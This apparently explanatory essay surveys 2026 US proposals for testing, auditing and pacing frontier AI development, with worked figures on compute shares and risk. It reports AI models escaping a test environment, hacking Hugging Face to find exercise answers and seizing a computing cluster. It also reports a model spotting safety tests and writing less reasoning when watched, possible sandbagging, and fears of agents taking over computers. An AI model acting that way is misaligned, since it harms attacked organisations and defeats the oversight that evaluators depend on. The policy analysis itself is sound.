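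The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft US House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have had CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier developers regularly. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. All frontier developers would face these audits, whether or not they were releasing a model. The draft did not require companies to take the auditors' advice, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which led many safety groups to oppose it.

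Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects, would test each large model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI R&D. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wants this power limited to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism. He says future systems may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

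Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal would require a test for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, if its developer either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). GPT-4's training took about twice that many operations, so most leading models would need a test. An equally dangerous model would be exempt if its developer was too small to meet either financial threshold.

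In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, lists independent third-party checks, mandatory safety plans and enforcement powers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on 21 July to test frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

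| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | Power over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | NSA and other agencies | Hacking ability, if the developer takes part | None | Signed 2 June |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Release of a highly capable model | Advice only | Company proposal |
| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Being a frontier developer | None in the draft | Revised as the FRONTIER Act |
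| Anthropic's proposal | Government agency or authorised private body | 10^25 operations and a large developer | Can block, delay or reverse | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent third parties | Duties vary with developer's size | Includes enforcement powers | In House committee |

Only the voluntary measure among these was in effect by December 2026. But the government had shown in June that it could use export law to halt a release without a published standard or an independent test.

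### Power and incumbents

Limited access gives a few companies and officials control over a valuable tool. Even after its June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would need the best cyber tools. The launch partners included several of the world's richest companies. A small competitor could not use the same model to scan its software, so its customers might reasonably prefer a product from a company that could.

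Anthropic's main answer is that the model also protects people who never use it, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. This is true of widely used software, but less so of the custom systems that a water company may have run for decades, which no large vendor will repair. The later expansions and the tiers that opened in October help with this problem, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

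Letting the government decide takes control away from the company but concentrates power in a different way. Transformer mentions reports that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking. Under the executive order, the same agency decides which models the scheme covers and may see them before other defenders do. It has an interest in getting flaws fixed at home but also in keeping some open abroad, and domestic and foreign targets often run the same software. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the administration was classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary scheme, and saw it as preparation for a licensing system.

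Compulsory testing could also protect the leading companies from competition. Khan compares it to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. A fixed cost of $5 million, for instance, would be trivial for OpenAI but might take a tenth of a young company's money. Anthropic's financial thresholds and the FRONTIER Act's tiers largely address this objection, but they do so by applying lighter rules to small developers. Those lighter rules matter more as training gets cheaper and distillation lets small companies copy some of the leaders' abilities.

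Large companies can also influence the tests. Much of the expertise is inside the laboratories, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with them. Khan argues that whoever defines the measurements decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law looks neutral. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the testing itself instead of building a market of private assessors paid by the developers. The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year. If five companies each released four covered models a year, that would be at most $5 million per model, since the money would also have to cover CAISI's other work.

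### Tiers of access by capability

In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that regulators, not developers, should decide who can use each kind of AI. The lowest tier would consist of deliberately limited models for learning, which anyone could use, even anonymously, and whose weights developers could publish. A middle tier for research and business would require registration and monitoring, both stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the frontier systems in the top tier, through services that record their activity and can revoke their access.

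Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety).

A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier. A less capable tutoring model would move to a higher tier if a school let it manage payments for weeks without supervision.

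This is a better guide to danger than training computation alone, but it would restrict far more than Mythos. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority to act, including many of the coding agents that ordinary programmers used in 2026. Vetting all their users would slow adoption as well as spread. The proposal also relies on top-tier weights staying unpublished in every country. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body, like the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols, but such a body could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that American regulators had placed in the top tier.

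### Sparing the users

Supporters of testing argue that rules on developers can make AI easier to adopt. If an independent body tests a model once for dangerous abilities, thousands of hospitals and small businesses don't each need to test it, just as passengers rely on an aircraft's safety certificate instead of inspecting the engines. Amodei wants strict rules for frontier models but worries that regulators will be too slow to approve what people make with them, such as new drugs. In its blueprint, OpenAI also seeks to avoid unnecessary barriers for companies that build products on frontier models.

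The argument works for dangers that are present wherever people use the model. A test for help with biological weapons is little help in predicting whether the model will miss sepsis in a particular hospital, so the hospital still needs its own checks. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are the subjects of most AI regulation. Rules on developers can also disrupt users. When the government acted against Fable 5, every customer lost access, and the safeguards that allowed its return refused more of their harmless requests.

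### Testing after the model is already in use

Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent problems that arise while the developer is using it internally. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist whose reaction Transformer collected, considered the executive order's 30-day review a reasonable compromise. But he pointed out that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the US House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so any duty that begins with deployment does not apply while only the developer uses the model.

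Testing can be dangerous too. In July, an OpenAI agent using an unreleased prototype escaped from a test environment where OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and hacked Hugging Face. A rule requiring evaluation before release would not have prevented this, because it happened during an evaluation.

OpenAI's blueprint would partly fill this gap with periodic outside assessments of internal deployment and automated AI R&D. The assessors would report to CAISI, which could not order the company to stop. Amodei's proposal would give the government that power, but as he describes it, the power would be used to block releases. A company whose model failed the test for loss of control might have to withhold it from customers while its own researchers kept using it to build the next model.

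## July to December 2026: proposals to slow development and leave use alone

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown in their own work. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

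The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) reports that he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adjust.

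The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that the signatories wanted only to prepare the means to slow down. People who disagreed about what to do next could therefore sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than that of 2026.

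Like the open letter of 2023, the statement left existing models alone. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as before. She also explains that no company wants to slow down first because, each week it waits, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. An agreement between companies might solve this, but rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Altman said that any slowdown must not look like collusion.

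### Why the signatories singled out AI research

Automated AI R&D differs from other uses of AI because its effects can compound. If a model speeds up work on its successor, the successor can speed up the next round even more, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Using the same model in a hospital may affect patients, but it doesn't speed up development of the next model.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found good evidence that AI was taking over more of this research. The length of the software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97% in under a week, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time.

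It was less clear how much this sped up progress overall. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. But in November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even a doubling is far slower than the scenario that worries the signatories most, in which models make large jumps every week or day.

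If progress became that fast, defenders would have less time to respond to each new hacking or biological capability, and an AI company's methods of controlling its models might not keep up. The company would also have far more capable models than the public, which could give it a great deal of power. Limits on adoption would not narrow that gap, and could widen it by keeping the public on weaker models.

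### The breach of Hugging Face

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking exercises, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the exercises. Many copies of the models worked together, and they also took over an OpenAI computing cluster.

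The breach happened while OpenAI was testing its own models, so it would have happened even if the government had banned chatbots in every school and office and OpenAI had refused to sell the stronger model to anyone. Better isolation of the test environment might have prevented it.

Other developers had similar failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had broken into other companies during security tests.

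Slower development would not have stopped the July breach either, since the models already existed. The case for pacing concerns later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If laboratories need a year to secure their test environments, pacing could delay such agents until that work is done.

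### Four ways to slow a laboratory

Shortly after the statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options the US government could impose on American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

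Under the second option, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for research that makes models more capable. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments contribute to both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be using its own computing power to produce results that its competitors could use.

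But a company that must publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would start with a requirement of about 5% until the government learned how to run the system.

The third option is to let companies use only older models in AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a new model immediately, while the developer's own researchers waited. This would reverse the usual order, in which staff use a model for weeks or months before the public does. It would also delay when a capable but untrustworthy model could secretly shape its successor.

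This rule has more effect when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model handles tasks about

2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4

times shorter than the newest one can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the factor would be 2^9, or 512. Someone who doubts that AI will improve so quickly can accept the rule at little cost, because it would then have little effect.

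The fourth option is a ceiling on the risk that each company may create, as judged by independent assessors. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% chance each month of an irreversible AI takeover, in a scenario where regulation cuts the total risk from 75% to about 40%. Three companies at that ceiling would reach the total in about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%.

If development took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. A regulator who slows development must therefore also lower the monthly limit, or the risk from the extra months will cancel the benefit. Even 1% is extremely high compared with American aviation rules, which allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

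Unlike a fixed share of computing power, a ceiling on risk rewards companies for choosing safer methods. A company might, for example, keep its models' reasoning readable even if this made them less efficient. But assessors would have to give a numerical estimate of a risk nobody has measured. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

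### What outside evaluators would check

All four options require someone to monitor what the companies do internally. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with roughly the same access as privileged employees, working for the government or for independent organisations. To enforce the 70% rule, the auditors would check that the computing power a company reports as serving customers is used for that purpose. The rule would also forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use, because a company could otherwise pay another firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data.

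To check the nine-month rule, auditors would instead have to look at what a new model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Writing a training program clearly does, but fixing a general-purpose tool that researchers also use is harder to classify. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection would help with both rules, especially if the penalties for cheating were severe.

Anthropic began giving METR's staff this kind of access in the autumn. The arrangement is voluntary, and evaluators who see a violation may be unable to stop it. Under the proposals, evaluators would check compliance with a legal limit that a government could enforce.

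### A floor under use instead of a cap

A limit on adoption caps how much people use AI, while the 70% rule sets a minimum share of computing power that goes to users. If the laboratory's total computing power stays the same, the two have opposite effects on development.

Suppose a laboratory divides 100 units of computing power as in Gan's economic models, with 45 for customers, 5 for safety research and 50 for capability research. The last column of the table uses Gan's square-root rule for the speed of research.

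| Rule | Customers | Safety research | Capability research | Time for 18 months of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5 | 50 | 18 months |
| Customers get at most 25 | 25 | 5 | 70 | 15 months |
| Customers get at least 70 | 70 | 5 | 25 | 25 months |
| Customers get at least 70 and safety at least 25 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 57 months |

The cap on customers frees 20 units. If the laboratory uses them for capability research, it reaches the dangerous stage about three months sooner. The floor takes 25 units away from that research and delays the same stage by about seven months. The combined rule slows development much more, though the estimate of 57 months is too optimistic. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research also improves capabilities, by as much as another 5% of computing power would. On that assumption, there are 10 effective units instead of 5, and development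 takes 40 months.

A real limit on adoption may not free any chips for research. If schools stop using a chatbot while businesses are still waiting for access, the laboratory can sell the spare capacity to those businesses. The cap in the example speeds up research because it limits all customers at once.

### Lower sales and the money for research

AI companies spend much of what customers pay them on more computing power. A limit on adoption that cuts sales could therefore slow development later, even if it frees chips at first.

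Suppose that each unit serving customers for a year earns enough to rent k units the next year, and that investors replace a fraction f of any lost income. If a cap moves x units from customers to capability research and stays in place, research gains x units in the first year. In each later year, compared with having no cap, it changes by

x × [1 − k(1 − f)].

The first part is the computing power that customers no longer use, and the second is the computing power that the laboratory can no longer afford. In the table, x is 20, as in the earlier example, and the values of k and f are only illustrative.

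| Units that one customer unit pays for (k) | Lost income that investors replace (f) | Change in research, first year | Change in research, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | +20 | +10 |
| 1.5 | None | +20 | −10 |
| 1.5 | Half | +20 | +5 |

In the second row, the early gain and the later losses cancel out after three years. The cap speeds up development if the dangerous stage arrives before then, and slows it if the stage arrives much later. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, which would leave little time for lost sales to slow development.

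A cap also makes access scarce, so the laboratory can charge more for what remains. If prices rose by half, the 25 units left for customers would earn as much as 37.5 did before, and the laboratory would lose income from the equivalent of 7.5 units instead of 20.

Investors may have the larger influence. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a laboratory can buy a lot of computing power before revenue from customers covers it. But investors provide this money because they expect sales to grow. They might ignore a one-year ban in schools but invest much less under a permanent national limit on AI at work. The revenue effect is therefore strongest for broad, lasting limits on adoption, and the public would also lose the most from those limits.

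The 70% floor raises income instead, if people will buy the extra capacity without a steep fall in prices. This does not undo the slowdown while the rule lasts, because the shares also apply to the larger total of computing power. The danger is that when the rule ends, a laboratory that has spent two years buying chips for customers could suddenly turn them all to research. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years, and has proposed that states be able to destroy each other's computing power if an agreement collapses.

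A floor could also speed up some of the harms that adoption limits address. Cheaper and more plentiful AI would encourage employers to automate jobs sooner, and organisations might grow dependent on it faster. The proposal trades a higher risk of these harms for more time before models arrive that nobody can control.

### Slowing research without slowing adoption

The Institute for Progress agreed that the government should prepare, but wanted its preparations to be worthwhile even if the danger never came. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives five criteria. A measure should apply only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the adoption of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. It should cost little, or have other benefits, if automated research proves harmless. It should not put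 cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

These criteria rule out broad limits on data centres, which restrict both research and ordinary use. The Institute for Progress fears that politicians will choose such limits if they are unprepared when a crisis comes. It proposes setting a threshold in advance for dangerous automated research. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications, researching safety or strengthening society's defences.

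Until then, it recommends measures such as $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing body, and a data centre built to show how one country could verify another's use of chips. These measures would not slow anything by themselves. Fist, Khan and colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because a government might do it badly.

The criterion about adoption is a sensible default for catastrophic risks that begin in a laboratory. It is less suitable for a gradual loss of control through dependence on AI, or for a tool that harms pupils. A government can slow research and also limit a particular use for a different reason.

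### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei moved from asking for preparation to asking for a slowdown, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly controlled group of agents might do. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have learned much from the weak models of that time. He argued that researchers could now study models that deceive people and carry out attacks, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

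His plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

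On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American law. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block their training or internal use as well as their release. This goes further than his proposal earlier in the year, which concentrated on releases. The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

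The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The fifth would moderate progress across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds that companies could not cross unless their safety and security improved to match.

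Amodei also announced voluntary measures at Anthropic. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into stronger ones, and it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Parekh, it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse. The pause on releases meant that Anthropic was slowing the spread of its products as well as their development.

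### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but found it far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the group's forecasting model to estimate the effects. If the 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

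These delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, with the help of an older model. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic would need six more generations of its model to reach dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

Postponing one training run has even less effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers can use the six weeks to develop better methods, so the later run produces a stronger model. The postponement may still improve security. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which could make its model weights harder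 to steal.

Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure time gained, not risk avoided. Two extra months could be very useful to a team close to solving a particular problem, but would be of little use if researchers do not know how to align a superintelligent system at all.

Amodei argues that a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" by showing that careful development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that even its safety standard is badly inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, that federal law should not stop states from adding stricter rules, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

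Liability cannot do the job alone, as both acknowledge, because a company can lose no more than it is worth.

### Doubts about the danger and the measurements

AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* criticises the assumption that the speed of AI research determines what happens to society. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues think reforming institutions matters more than slowing frontier development. They are equally critical of people who limit adoption just to preserve existing professions and procedures. They accept, however, that slowing change can provide valuable time.

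Their view makes pacing less urgent, but it also implies that pacing would do less harm, because hospitals and businesses that take decades to make full use of existing models would lose little if the next one came a year late. Even the AI Futures Project's members disagree about when pacing should start. In the summer, some thought aggressive pacing would clearly be good immediately, while others thought it would do little good until AI could fully automate software engineering, which they expected between 2027 and 2030.

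CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause extreme acceleration, but they agreed that the possibility justified preparation.

Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. This is a serious problem for Amodei's fifth principle, because a capability threshold works only if tests can show when a model has crossed it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, or its developer might train it to.

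The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect much of this by training the model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether its performance jumps. Rules about computing power avoid part of the problem, since auditors can count chips and hours without knowing exactly how capable a model is. That is one reason Lifland now prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research over Amodei's thresholds. But such limits weaken as algorithms improve, so a government would still need some measure of capability to know when to tighten them.

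### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the most common objection to an American slowdown, that China would continue and take the lead. It argues that Chinese laboratories keep up by learning from American models through distillation, copying methods that American companies have already proved, and buying training materials more cheaply a few months later. Without this help, they would be about 13 or 14 months behind, roughly twice the present gap. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have fewer new ideas and models to follow.

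American laboratories also have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Suppose that both countries use half of theirs for capability research, and that American companies then cut this to 10%. They would still have

16 × 10/50 = 3.2

times as much computing power for that research as the Chinese. At 5%, the strictest version of the AI Futures Project's rule, they would have 1.6 times as much. Chinese companies could shift more of their own chips to research, so the advantage might disappear under the strictest rule, but a moderate slowdown would leave a good deal of it.

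The estimate of what China gains from distillation depends heavily on a few experiments, and American developers are now trying to block distillation. If they succeed, Chinese laboratories will lose less help when the Americans slow down, though they will also be further behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, and the United States could speed up again before then.

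Amodei would try to extend that year with stronger export controls, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection of model weights. The extra time helps only if a law or agreement makes American developers use it for safety. American companies gain little by building a model first if China can steal it, so a slowdown that gave them time to secure their weights might even increase their effective lead.

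An American developer that holds back a new model for months may still lose customers to rivals at home or abroad, which is why the proposals apply to every frontier company at once. ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese companies.

A year may not be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects that learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years. If Lifland is right, the United States cannot solve the problem by using up its lead, so it needs an agreement with China.

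### The call for an international halt

Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. American companies would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as their lead allowed. The AI Futures Project had described such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the plan includes a pause of a couple of years during which existing models continue to drive economic growth.

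In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver has to stop, because nobody knows how far away the edge is.

The comparison is strongest if one more model could be fatal. It leaves out what researchers learn by studying each new model, which Amodei considers essential, and the possibility that other developers may not stop. If a halt covered only American companies, they would lose their lead within about a year. An international halt could last much longer if governments solved the problems of hidden chips and inspection that Barnett describes.

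US Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The law would allow people to keep using the models of 2026, but someone would have to decide in advance which future models humans could control.

### The response of governments

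President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. This reply was not surprising, because Amodei had combined an appeal for cooperation with a call for tighter export controls, which critics in China could cite as evidence that the appeal was insincere.

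The United States and China later took smaller steps. They set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and leading American companies signed a White House agreement to regulate themselves. Amodei wrote that the agreement encouraged embedded evaluators. The agreement set no binding limit on the speed of AI development, and he argued in November that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one company that ignored the rules could put everyone at risk.

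*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's five principles were received coolly outside Anthropic. Their prospects depend partly on the next Congress, which takes office in January 2027 and in which Democrats will control both chambers. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, said that some Republicans might now cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed.

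Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Public opinion is on their side, since 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but those 67% may want anything from fewer data centres to a ban on superintelligence.

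Wiblin expects narrower measures to attract more Republican votes. Congress could, for example, require companies to protect their model weights from foreign governments before training more powerful models. A developer with poor security would have to delay its next model, but its customers could keep using the current one.
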